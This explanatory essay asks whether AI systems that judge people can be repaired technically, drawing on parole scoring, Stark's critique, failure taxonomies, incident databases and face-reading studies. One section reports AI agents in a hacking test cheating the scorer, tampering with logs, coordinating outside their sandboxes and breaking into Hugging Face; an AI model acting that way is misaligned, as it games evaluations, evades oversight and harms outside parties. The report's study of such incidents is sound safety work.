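# Can AI systems built on false assumptions be repaired by technical means?

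## The dispute and the terms it uses

Courts, hospitals, insurers and welfare offices use computer systems to sort people. A judge may consult a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial, and a child welfare office may use one to choose which reports of neglect to investigate. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from recorded examples instead of following one written by a person. Some of the systems have done serious harm, and people disagree about the cause. Some blame bad users or faulty engineering, and propose better data, more accurate models and closer supervision. Critics answer that some of the systems start from a false idea about people, and that these improvements cannot repair such systems.

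A system can work just as its maker intended and still wrong people. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which prisoners would return to crime after release. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how Burgess scored 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job, as 0 or 1 and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points in their favour, one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. The forecast was good, but a board that refused parole to everyone below five points would have relied on what other men had done to keep six men in prison who would not have committed another crime.

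One response is to look for a twenty-second fact that distinguishes the six from the nineteen. Another is to say that nobody should lose their liberty because of a table, however good the table is. Most arguments about AI systems that judge people involve the same disagreement. When such a system does harm, people disagree about whether changing the system can fix the problem or whether the problem lies in an assumption that every version would share.

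Misuse is harm caused by someone using a working system for a bad purpose. Malfunction is harm caused by a system not behaving as its makers intended. A conceptual fault is a false or empty assumption that would make a system fail even if people built and used it exactly as intended. A technical fix changes the data, labels, model, threshold or testing without changing the system's purpose. A non-technical remedy is a change outside the system, such as a ban, a burden of proof, a right of appeal, compensation or a decision not to build.

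Opinion on what to do falls roughly into three camps, though many people belong to two. Some would repair the system, and researchers have built tools for this, including software that measures how much worse a model performs for one group than for another. Some would leave the system running and regulate its use. Canada, for instance, has since 2019 required government agencies to assess the impact of the algorithms they use. Others would not build the system. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, draw on the tradition of refusing technology when they object to the usual ethics checklists. Teams use these checklists to confirm that they have taken every step before release, which presupposes that the model will be released. The paper's authors would rather ask whether a model is appropriate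 in that setting at all.

### Weinberg's technological fix

People have long hoped that engineering could settle social questions. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined the term "technological fix" for this in 1965, according to Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*. That August, the harsh police treatment of an African-American motorist set off a week of rioting in the Watts neighbourhood of Los Angeles. Two days after the riots ended, Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's special assistant for science and proposed air-conditioning slum dwellings, since riots seemed to come in the hottest weather. In another letter he put the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 homes. He hoped this would calm things long enough for deeper social changes to take hold.

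*Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) made the general argument a year later. Weinberg reasoned that social problems are hard because solving them means persuading a great many people to behave differently, whereas an engineering project requires far fewer decisions. A technological fix would therefore remove the social problem without requiring anyone to change their attitudes, or would at least make it easier to resolve. An intrauterine device requires one decision, while the contraceptive pill requires one every day. A safer car protects drunk drivers whom no campaign has reformed. Weinberg also counted the hydrogen bomb as a fix for war.

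The historian Thomas Hughes later wrote, in a line Johnston quotes, that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix". Weinberg had conceded much of this at the start. He called such fixes "incomplete and metastable", meaning they hold only until something disturbs them. He also granted that they tend to replace one social problem with another and that technology would never make social engineering unnecessary.

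A technical fix to an AI system is narrower than what Weinberg had in mind, since it repairs a technology and not a society. His examples are still instructive because they show that better engineering helps only if the premise behind it is true, a point he did not dwell on. The safer car works because crashes hurt people through forces that a better car can absorb. The air conditioners rested on a guess that personal discomfort was a root cause of the riots. If people rioted over policing and poverty, a quieter or cheaper air conditioner would not have helped prevent them.

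### Stark's argument

The media scholar Luke Stark (2023) argues in *Artificial intelligence and the conjectural sciences* that much of the machine learning now applied to people is based on a false premise. He starts from the work of the Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg.

Ginzburg (1980), in *Morelli, Freud and Sherlock Holmes*, first published in Italian in 1979, contrasts two ways of gaining knowledge. Galileo's physics relied on repeated measurement and reached general laws by ignoring whatever was peculiar to the individual case. Hunters, physicians and historians cannot work this way because they want to know about a particular animal, patient or event, which they infer from traces. Ginzburg's opening example is Giovanni Morelli, who in the 1870s attributed old paintings by their earlobes and fingernails, on the theory that copyists take care over prominent features, such as a famous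 smile, but not over minor details. Stark calls Galileo's kind of knowledge empirical science and the reading of clues conjectural science. Conjectural inference, which philosophers also call abduction, is reasoning from clues to the most plausible explanation of a single case.

Ginzburg did not look down on conjecture. He thought that it depended on long experience of concrete cases and usually lost its flexibility when people wrote it down as a system. For example, the treatises on physiognomy, the supposed art of judging character from appearance, are rigid and schematic compared with how shrewdly a card player may read faces.

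Stark argues that machine learning does to conjecture what those treatises did, on an enormous scale. He points to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 urged his colleagues to look for functions that predict well even if nobody knows how nature produces the outcome. Such a model is a best guess, and what counts as best depends on which data its makers happened to have and what they wanted the model for. Stark calls this automated conjecture. He objects that its makers and buyers treat the guess as a law because it comes with numbers.

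The argument depends most on the claim that people who act on a model's output treat a pattern true of most people in a group as true of each member, when it may not be. Stark calls this the ecological fallacy, though statisticians usually keep that term for the narrower mistake of inferring how two traits are related in individuals from how their averages are related across groups. He adds that a pattern may stop holding when social conditions change, and that some of the regularity in data about people comes from how institutions collect it. People also change their behaviour in response to the categories institutions put them in.

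Stark concludes from this that if the automated inferences are faulty, "no amount of technical or regulatory buttressing can ever set them aright". His main example is a 2018 study that used a neural network to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. He wants an outright ban on physiognomic AI, which infers character, identity or social worth from a person's appearance, and he considers inferences about personality, criminality and emotional state unfit for automation. Since he supports a legal ban, he probably uses "regulatory buttressing" to mean rules that keep a faulty system in service, such as audits and notices.

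### How much the argument rules out

Almost anyone could accept the conclusion that if an inference is faulty, propping it up will not help. The harder task is to show that a given inference is faulty. Calling it conjectural does not show this, because Stark grants that all science involves conjecture and that scientists could not operate without it.

The argument has a wide reading and a narrow one. On the wide reading, all machine learning about people is unsound. Some of Stark's sentences support this, such as his denial that anyone can reliably aggregate individual human actions into general, repeatable rules. Taken literally, that would rule out life insurance as well as face-reading. On the narrow reading, only some predictions about people are unsound, and the critic has to say which and why. Stark's wording often fits this reading better, since he speaks of "certain classes" of claims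 and of "most human sciences", and the uses he would ban are specific.

Ginzburg's own essay provides evidence against the wide reading. Ginzburg notes that the earliest and most successful attempts to apply mathematics to human affairs dealt with birth, procreation and death, which are regular enough to count. Fingerprints are even better evidence because they are clues in exactly Morelli's sense, trivial details outside anyone's control. William Herschel, a British official in Bengal, adopted the local custom of marking documents with an inked fingertip and tested it for 17 years. Francis Galton then turned it into a general method of identification, which spread around the world. Galton also looked for signs of race in fingerprints but failed to find them. He used the same marks and the same style of reasoning in both inquiries, and he could not have predicted from any theory about kinds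 of science which inference would hold up under testing.

Settling what kind of inference machine learning performs does not help much either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes it as automated induction, or reasoning from particular observations to general claims. *Practical machine learning is learning on small samples* (2025) is closer to Stark. It holds that choosing the hypothesis that best agrees with the training data is abduction as the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined it, and that induction begins only when someone then extends the hypothesis to new cases. But *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats inventing new explanatory hypotheses as a key feature of abduction, and a program that outputs a risk score does not explain anything. In *Carlo Ginzburg in Conversation with Filippo Barbera and Maurizio Catino* (2026), Ginzburg called the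 likeness between his method and abduction "quite generic". He also thought that AI might well combine his way of reading clues with quantitative analysis, though he said he knew nothing about the subject.

The classification matters less than one might expect. In *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, Sublime (2024) writes from inside the field and takes machine learning to be induction, but still reaches a conclusion close to Stark's. Sublime accepts that the correlations these programs find are mostly real, but argues that designers and users mistake them for causes, and that removing bias from the training data does not correct that mistake.

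The remaining issue is the inference from a group to an individual. Psychologists argued over it long before the term "machine learning" existed, and Recht revisits their dispute. In 1942 Gordon Allport attacked the idea that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, then a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of doing so. Allport said that the delinquent will either reoffend or not, and that the causes lie in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered objections of this kind by arguing that if every patient were unique in the required sense, a doctor's experience would be worthless too, because the doctor also relies on what happened to earlier patients, perhaps only two or three of them. Hill's reply also bears on Stark's contrast between the rigid model and the practical judgement of an experienced person, because that person's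 experience consists of other cases.

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that a statistical rule would predict at least as well as an expert given the same information, and later reviews have largely supported him. In 2000, Grove and colleagues compared statistical rules with experts on 136 predictions. The rules did clearly better in 46 percent, the experts did clearly better in fewer than 6 percent, and the two did about equally well in 48 percent. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions, Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that statistics did better in 52 percent and clinicians in 10 percent.

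Recht accepts these results but argues that they are unsurprising. Meehl's comparison covers questions with a short list of possible answers and machine-readable data, and it scores each method by its average success. If the future resembles the past, a rule chosen for its average success will win such a comparison, which Recht calls a rigged game. Meehl himself gave an example of what an average can hide. A table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but a human observer knows that he has a broken leg this Friday and so is unlikely to go.

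It is not a fallacy to report that 19 of 25 men with a given score went back to crime. But anyone who treats the next man with that score as a criminal goes beyond the figures, and has also decided, perhaps without noticing, that it is acceptable to hold six men wrongly in order to hold nineteen rightly. No statistic can justify that decision. The objection is strong against false certainty and certain uses of a forecast. It seems to me too weak against forecasting itself, and the narrow reading of Stark is the one worth testing.

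### The case for repair

The opposing view is strongest when we compare a system with whatever would replace it. A model turns data into a number, and people can use the same model for opposite ends. Burgess, for example, offered his score in support of a more liberal parole system. People can also count a model's errors, which they can seldom do with hunches, and then work to reduce them. Burgess compared his score with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Of the men one psychiatrist expected to break parole, 30 percent did so, as did 51 percent of those the other expected to. Burgess's rule also reached 51 percent, and it gave a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". Refusing to use the score would have left the predictions to the psychiatrists.

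How far technical means can repair a system depends on what its data measure. In an invented example, a university wants to find which of its 1,000 students need help with their studies. Need is the construct, the thing one wants to know about a person but cannot observe directly. The university has no record of need, so it trains a model to predict which students will visit the tutoring centre. Visits are the label, the recorded variable that stands in for the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a label or score measures the construct it is supposed to measure.

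Suppose 50 of 1,000 students need help. The base rate, the share of a population that has the trait in question, is then 5 percent. Leaving the label aside, suppose also that the system flags 80 percent of the students who need help (the detection rate) and 10 percent of those who do not (the false alarm rate). It flags 40 of the 50, and also 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 flagged students, about 30 percent, need help. The share of flagged people who have the trait is called the positive predictive value. With base rate b, detection rate s and false alarm rate f, it equals sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). If 200 students needed help, the same system would have a positive predictive value of 67 percent. Overall accuracy does not show how many of the flagged students need help. The system is right about nearly 90 percent of all students, but a system that flagged nobody would be right about 95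 percent.

A technical fix can help here. If the engineers cut the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 2 percent and the system still catches the same 40 students, the positive predictive value rises from 30 to 68 percent.

Suppose the label for needing help is a visit to the tutoring centre. Of the 50 students who visit, 30 need help and the other 20 come because a course gives credit for it. Another 20 students need help but never come because they work in the afternoons. A model that predicted visits perfectly would flag the 20 students who came only for credit and miss the 20 who work in the afternoons, but its test results would show no errors. More records of visits would not change this. The university would discover the problem only by finding out in some other way who needs help.

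This is why Coston and colleagues treat validity as a precondition of fairness and the other values that people want from such systems. An engineer who equalises error rates between two groups equalises errors in predicting the label. If the label is a poor measure of the construct, nobody knows how this affects errors about the construct itself. The claim that tools are neutral needs a similar qualification. An astronomer or a parole board can use the same curve-fitting program, but a program built only to read criminality from a face depends on the assumption that faces reveal criminality, however good the user's intentions.

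### Five assumptions that can fail

The argument between Stark and the repairers is easier to judge if we know which assumption a system depends on. There are at least five, and one may hold for a system while another does not.

1. The category exists. Some ideas about people name nothing. The nineteenth-century physician Cesare Lombroso held that criminals were a born type, whom one could recognise by features of the face and body. A program that looks for Lombroso's born criminal has nothing to find, and sharper cameras or a larger training set will not supply it.

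2. The data carry a signal of it. A trait can be real and leave no trace in the records to hand. The university's students do differ in how much help they need, but their library loans may reveal nothing about it. The data may also carry a signal of something else that happened to accompany the trait in the training examples, in which case the model will do well in testing and badly elsewhere. New data can cure this, provided that a signal exists somewhere.

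3. The label measures it. Developers who want to predict reoffending often train their models on re-arrest. As Coston and colleagues point out, arrests differ by race even for crimes that differ little in prevalence between races, so a model may be accurate about arrests and quite inaccurate about crime. A better label would be a technical fix, if anyone has recorded one.

4. Group patterns settle individual cases. They never do so with certainty, and the practical question is how much certainty a given use requires. An insurer can set its prices by group rates because its mistakes even out over thousands of customers. They do not even out for a prisoner, who serves one sentence. A more accurate model shrinks the number of people whom it gets wrong without giving any of them a reason to accept the result.

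5. A good prediction makes a good decision. Predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and to decide about the person on that prediction, takes this for granted. Yet knowing who will fail a course does not tell a university whether to send a tutor or a warning letter, and the letter might drive the student out. Medicine has the same gap. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) accepts that statistical predictions beat clinical judgement when both use the same facts about a patient, and denies that this is enough to show that doctors should have to follow standard guidelines. The psychologists had compared assessments of risk, and a doctor must also choose a treatment.

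## How much recorded harm is put down to misuse, malfunction or a false premise

If false assumptions about people cause much of the harm from AI, official accounts of that harm should include them. The most prominent account is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It sorts risks into three groups. Malicious use covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and the loss of human control over AI. Systemic risks come from wide adoption, and the report discusses two of them, disruption of the labour market and damage to people's ability to make informed choices.

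A conceptual fault does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. Suppose an employer buys a program that scores job applicants' honesty from video and uses it in good faith, but the premise is false. Nobody is acting maliciously, and the harm falls on particular applicants. That leaves malfunction. The report defines reliability as the extent to which a system "functions as intended by the developer or user", so whether this program has malfunctioned depends largely on what was intended. It may be reliable if the developer intended it to reproduce the scores in its training data, but it is broken if the developer intended it to detect dishonesty, even though the fault is in the premise and not the code.

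The report's own examples of unreliability are simpler. Language models cite nonexistent legal precedents, get sums wrong, or misclassify an image because the lighting has changed. In each case a right answer exists and the system missed it, so the suggested remedies are mostly technical, such as training on harder inputs or letting the model look facts up in a database.

The report's scope explains part of the gap. It covers general-purpose AI, such as language models, so it leaves out most single-purpose systems that score defendants or benefit claimants. The 2026 edition also concentrates on risks at the frontier and omits bias, which the 2025 edition covered. The report's omission of false premises is therefore not evidence that they are rare.

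An earlier report in the series, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came closer. It reprinted a table of AI failures that begins with "impossible tasks". Deborah Raji, lead author of the study that the table came from, was in the interim report's writing group. The 2026 edition's chapter on malfunctions has a different table, which lists hallucination, reasoning failures, unfamiliar inputs, misuse of tools by AI agents, and conflict between agents.

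The interim report had already weakened the idea, however. Raji's study had meant tasks that no system could ever do, whereas the report described an impossible task as one that goes beyond a system's capability. The report's first example was that language models knew nothing of events after their training ended. Technical fixes can ease limits of this kind, and the report noted that developers had since done so by letting models retrieve information from databases.

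### The 2022 taxonomy of failures

Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that both critics and promoters of AI tend to assume that the products work. AI ethics guidelines are concerned with bad actors misusing a capable system, and fairness researchers try to balance fairness against an accuracy that nobody has checked. Audits of hiring tools, for example, mostly test whether the tool selects enough people from protected groups, and rarely test whether it can pick good employees.

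To show how often the assumption fails, they used the AIAAIC repository, a public spreadsheet of AI controversies compiled by journalism professionals. From more than 800 cases they kept 283, dated 2012 to 2021, in which the technology was claimed to be AI, machine learning or data-driven and its own failure caused the reported harm. They divided the cases among themselves, tagged each with the element or cause of the failure, and met between rounds to merge and regroup the tags. They ended up with ten kinds of failure in four families, which they illustrated with well-known cases from the press and the academic literature.

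| Family | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Inferring criminality from a face |
| | Practically impossible | Predicting crime from police records |
| Engineering failures | Design | Voice recognition that accused tens of thousands of language-test candidates of cheating |
| | Implementation | An Idaho formula for disability assistance, whose makers had to discard two-thirds of their records |
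| | Missing safety features | A smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that an accidental wave could switch off |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness | A search engine that answered a question about seizures with a list of things not to do |
| | Adversarial attack | 3D-printed masks that fool face detection |
| | Unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police running unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's face searches |
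| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | An "AI" bookkeeping service in which human accountants did most of the work |
| | Misrepresented capabilities | Face recognition that Amazon marketed to police at match thresholds of 80 or 85 percent, before saying they should use 95 or 99 |

Better engineering, testing or honesty could in principle fix eight of the ten kinds of failure. The language-test case shows how much harm such a failure can do. In 2014 BBC journalists found organised cheating in English tests that foreign students took for British visas. The testing company searched its recordings for voices that suggested a stand-in had taken the test, and classed 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to check the results. Experts' estimates of the error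 rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent. If that means the share of accusations that were wrong, between about 340 and 10,000 people were wrongly accused. Of 12,500 people who appealed against immigration decisions, 3,600 won. The premise was still sound, because a recording can carry real evidence of who is speaking. The innocent needed a stricter threshold and a fair hearing, and a fair hearing is not a technical fix.

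The first family differs from the others because the task itself is impossible, either conceptually or practically. A task is conceptually impossible if there is "no plausible connection between observable data and the proposed target". The paper's main example is a 2020 claim by researchers at Harrisburg University that they could predict criminality from faces "with no racial bias". A task is practically impossible if the target is real but nobody has data that could represent it. Crime, for example, has a fairly fixed definition, but victims report some crimes more than others, police find more crime where they patrol more, and some records come from periods of unlawful policing. There is no complete and accurate record of when and where crimes occur, and Raji and colleagues think there never will be.

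Of the five assumptions set out earlier, a conceptually impossible task fails on the category or the signal, and a practically impossible one usually fails on the label. Raji and colleagues point out that a practically impossible task may be feasible for a different group of developers. They blame several failed medical projects on American health records, which are fragmented and organised around billing. A country with better records might succeed with the same model, so sometimes an institution has to change before an engineer can help.

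They also warn critics against relying too heavily on claims that a task is impossible. Such claims may rest on "philosophical, controversial, or morally contested grounds", which makes them hard to use in practice, so a critic may also need evidence of more ordinary failures. This advice is sensible, because a measured error rate persuades people who would not accept an argument about the nature of criminality, and a product that cannot do what its seller claims may break consumer-protection law. But if someone objects to a face-reading program because it is wrong 30 percent of the time, the maker can respond with a version that is wrong 20 percent of the time.

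We cannot learn from the study how common each family is relative to misuse, because its selection rule excluded cases in which the technology worked and someone abused it. The tagging also identified kinds of failure and did not measure how often they occurred. For frequencies we have to look at the incident databases.

### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses, can be filtered by several classification schemes. One scheme, from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had been applied to 988 incidents by July 2026. Of these, 560 were classed as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as neither. By subject, the largest group was malicious actors and misuse (283 incidents), followed by system failures and limitations (261), discrimination and toxic content (219), misinformation (109), and privacy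 and security (76).

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to apply the same scheme to the whole database. An earlier version classed 51 percent of incidents as intentional. Malicious actors accounted for 35 percent of all incidents but 57 percent of those from 2025, and 329 of the 426 incidents in that group involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. In November 2026 MIT still put the intentional share at about half, and malicious actors accounted for the most incidents, followed by system failures. The most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos.

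The trend supports the view that bad users are to blame. According to MIT, the share of incidents caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to lack of capability or robustness fell. An increase in scams would shrink the second share even if systems failed as often as before, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that general-purpose systems had become more reliable on the whole.

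Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, accounts for much of this shift. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents involving such systems and attributed most of them to the way people used the system. They started from Raji and colleagues' taxonomy, which covers engineering failures, but had to add other kinds of failure to account for many of the incidents. Most of the harm fell on people other than the user. Uses such as cloning a voice or faking a nude photograph do not depend on a false theory of human nature. These systems do harm because they work, so Li and colleagues recommend giving priority to non-technical measures such as public education, disclosure and careful regulation.

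The MIT AI Risk Repository, from which the tracker takes its categories, is often mentioned alongside these counts, but it lists risks that experts have named, whether or not anyone has been harmed by them. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 such risks from 74 existing classifications. MIT Sloan reported that in an earlier version, 51 percent of the risks were attributed to AI and 34 percent to humans, while 35 percent were classed as intentional and 37 percent as unintentional.

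### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best recent evidence for taking malfunction seriously is a single event in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

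The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, each in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside. But about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings a day after the report came out, wrote that the agents found a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

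The agents pursued a high score by means their developer had not intended, which is a malfunction. No person wanted this outcome, and no false idea about people lay behind it. Stronger isolation and a scorer that is harder to fool are technical fixes, because they leave the purpose of the test intact. The case is therefore evidence against the view that false premises are the whole problem with AI. The scale was also new. As recently as February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had described attempts by models to evade oversight as rudimentary and mostly confined to the laboratory, and in 2022 Raji and colleagues had called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature".

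Even in this case, the investigation did not establish the cause. The Decoder reported that METR later called for deeper investigations of such events, to determine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address its underlying cause.

### Why the counts cannot settle the dispute

A false premise seldom produces an event. In the previous section's invented university, the 20 students the model missed would never find out, and neither would a reporter. Li and colleagues note that both databases they used define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be sudden, so they tend to leave out harm that builds up slowly. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, adds that the AI Incident Database depends on journalists and so contains too many striking cases.

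Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied more than 200 incidents and found six ways in which harm comes about. Three are intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and what Hoffmann calls integration harm, the unintended harm that results from putting a system into a particular setting. Integration harm is the closest category in any of these incident schemes to a conceptual fault, because it doesn't require an error by the machine. It is broader, though, since a system built on a true premise can still cause harm in the wrong setting. Hoffmann suspects that the databases undercount integration harm and warns that safeguards aimed only at the model could miss it.

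The choice of categories also determines which causes a count can find. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* (goals, methods and failures) scheme records the technical causes of each incident. The most frequent confirmed causes are failure to generalise to new cases (68 incidents), unsafe exposure or access (47) and lack of transparency (42). *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) used a different taxonomy on privacy and ethical incidents and traced many of them to poor decisions by organisations and failure to comply with the law. In MIT's scheme, a program that claimed to read honesty from faces could go under lack of capability, unfair discrimination or failure of governance, but none of these categories would identify the false premise. The number of conceptual faults in the tracker is therefore unknown.

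The tracker does estimate how many incidents involve systems that European law would forbid outright, and in November 2026 MIT put the figure at 5 percent. This is a poor substitute, since a legislature may ban a system precisely because it works. The classifications are also uncertain. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.56 for the level of risk under European law and 0.31 for the severity of the harm. These scores are rough because they are based on only ten incidents.

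Most harms also have more than one cause. MIT's tracker assigns each incident a single subject, whereas Li and colleagues recorded every contributing failure. Raji and colleagues list IBM's failed attempt to support cancer treatment with Watson as both a practically impossible task and a case of exaggerated claims. Aviation investigators expect multiple causes, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an aviation scheme that looks for them at four levels, including the organisation and its supervisors as well as whoever made the final mistake. Aviation can do this because reporting is mandatory and investigators get access. Pittaras and McGregor write in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that the causes of AI incidents are "seldom known by outsiders".

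A count of incidents also does not measure harm. A database with one entry per incident would give the invalidation of about 34,000 language tests the same weight as one faked video of a celebrity.

Better incident counts would not affect Stark's claim that certain systems cannot be repaired. The claim could be true of a particular system even if such systems caused one incident in a thousand, so testing it means examining systems one at a time. Counts could help a government decide where to spend its money, and the current ones are a reason to spend a good deal of it on fighting fraud and deepfakes.

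## Reading character from faces

Stark, like Raji and colleagues, chose face-reading as a clear case of a task that engineering cannot fix. Modern evidence seems at first to contradict them. Researchers have published programs that distinguish photographs of criminals from those of other men with about 90 percent accuracy, and others that can tell which of two men is gay about as often. Critics who reject the premise that faces reveal such traits have to explain how the programs reach this accuracy.

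Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, define physiognomic AI as software that uses people's physical or behavioural characteristics to infer, or to rank them by, their body composition, protected class status, character, capabilities or future social outcomes. This very wide definition covers both a program that estimates body mass from a photograph, which can be checked with scales, and one that is said to identify criminals. Stark and Hutson also say such systems predict no better than random number generators. Several of the systems discussed below do predict better than that, so the better objection is about what their predictions mean.

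### Lombroso, Galton and Goring

Cesare Lombroso came to the study of criminals from psychiatry. He recalled that he first used skull measurements to examine mental patients, then tried to use them to tell criminals from lunatics. During an autopsy on an alleged criminal named Giuseppe Villella, he noticed a hollow at the back of the skull that reminded him of apes and of what he called inferior races. He came to believe that born criminals were throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution, and he called the bodily marks that identified them stigmata. According to Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, his research was eventually discredited because it lacked valid control groups. Without them, he could not show whether marks common among prisoners were any less common in other people.

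In the late 1870s, Francis Galton looked for the criminal type by exposing portraits of convicts one after another on a single photographic plate, so that shared features would reinforce each other and the rest would blur. The composite faces looked more respectable than the individual convicts. Galton concluded that the villainous irregularities had cancelled out, leaving only what the men had in common with everyone else.

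The largest test came from Charles Goring, a medical officer in English prisons. Another doctor began the survey in 1901. Goring took it over about three years later and published it in 1913 as *The English Convict*. He assembled data on 96 traits of more than 3,000 convicts, with help from the statistician Karl Pearson's laboratory. Driver (1957), in *Pioneers in Criminology XIV*, explains that Goring objected less to Lombroso's findings than to his method. Lombroso had judged anomalies by eye, treated anything unusual as diseased, and produced results that other observers could not reproduce. To show how unreliable the eye was, Goring compared a composite of 30 imaginative portraits of criminals with a composite of 30 photographs of real ones, and the two looked markedly different.

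Goring had few measurements of men outside prison, so for most traits he compared convicts with each other. He reasoned that if a criminal nature showed in the body, the signs should be stronger in men with more convictions or longer sentences, and should differ between types of criminal, such as burglars and fraudsters. He examined 37 physical traits. Only six correlated above 0.15 with the type of crime. The average correlation was 0.107, compared with about 0.075 expected from chance alone. For a few traits, including head shape, eye colour and left-handedness, he could also compare convicts with students, professors, schoolboys, German recruits and British Royal Engineers. The only significant difference was that the convicts' heads were slightly smaller than the Engineers'.

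Convicts tended to be shorter and lighter than the general population, except for fraudsters. Goring attributed this to selection, because weak men find it harder to escape arrest and the social classes that supplied most prisoners were shorter anyway. A newspaper report of the time, *Head of the Convict*, announced "Crime not revealed in faces".

Goring's refutation of Lombroso was weaker than its reputation suggests. Critics objected that students and Engineers do not come from the same parts of society as most prisoners, and that different people had measured the groups in different ways. Goring also rejected Lombroso's stigmata but kept the idea of an inborn criminal nature. He assumed a "criminal diathesis", a constitutional tendency present in everyone and strong in some, and traced it mainly to low intelligence, which the investigators had rated by impression although a standard test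 was available. He then recommended regulating the reproduction of people with the associated traits. Evidence that criminals' faces differ from other people's, or that they do not, does not settle whether criminality is inborn.

### Criminality from identity photographs

A November 2016 study by the computer scientists Wu and Zhang seemed to overturn Goring's result. Their *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) reprints the study with an answer to critics. Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars, and counted 730 of the men as criminals. They trained four kinds of program to tell these men from the rest. The best, a neural network, classified 89.5 percent of the photographs correctly. A program that called every man innocent would have been right for about 61 percent.

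Wu and Zhang wrote that they had expected to refute physiognomy, and they tested several other explanations. They cropped the pictures to the face and upper neck, removed the colour and evened out the lighting. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the programs, accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that the programs had not merely memorised the pictures. They then added enough visual noise to mask the traces that individual cameras leave in an image, and the network was still 77 percent accurate.

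Each of these technical fixes is reasonable for the fault it addresses. The main problem was that the two groups of photographs came from different sources. Police authorities had published 330 of the criminals' photographs as pictures of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest in confidence. The other men's photographs came from the web, and most were official portraits for the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agencies. The random-label test cannot detect this problem, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between label and source.

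The difference in source matters because people pose differently for different purposes. A man posing for his firm's website wants clients to like him, but he has no such reason to look pleasant for an identity card. The features that Wu and Zhang found most useful for telling criminals from non-criminals fit this explanation. In the criminals, the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was about 20 percent smaller, and the upper lip was about 23 percent more curved. Critics said that the program might be detecting smiles, which widen the mouth and flatten the upper lip. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smile in the typical non-criminal faces, and thought only that they looked somewhat more relaxed. But a relaxed look is also an expression, and Wu and Zhang admitted that they had not controlled for expressions that faint.

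They also conceded that they could not control for social class, and suspected that doing so would lower the program's accuracy. They called it "a serious oversight" to have treated court convictions as the truth about who is a criminal, and they opposed any practical use of the program. One of their results was close to Galton's. When they averaged the faces in each group, the two averages looked almost identical. They concluded that there is no typical criminal face and proposed that criminals' faces vary more than other people's.

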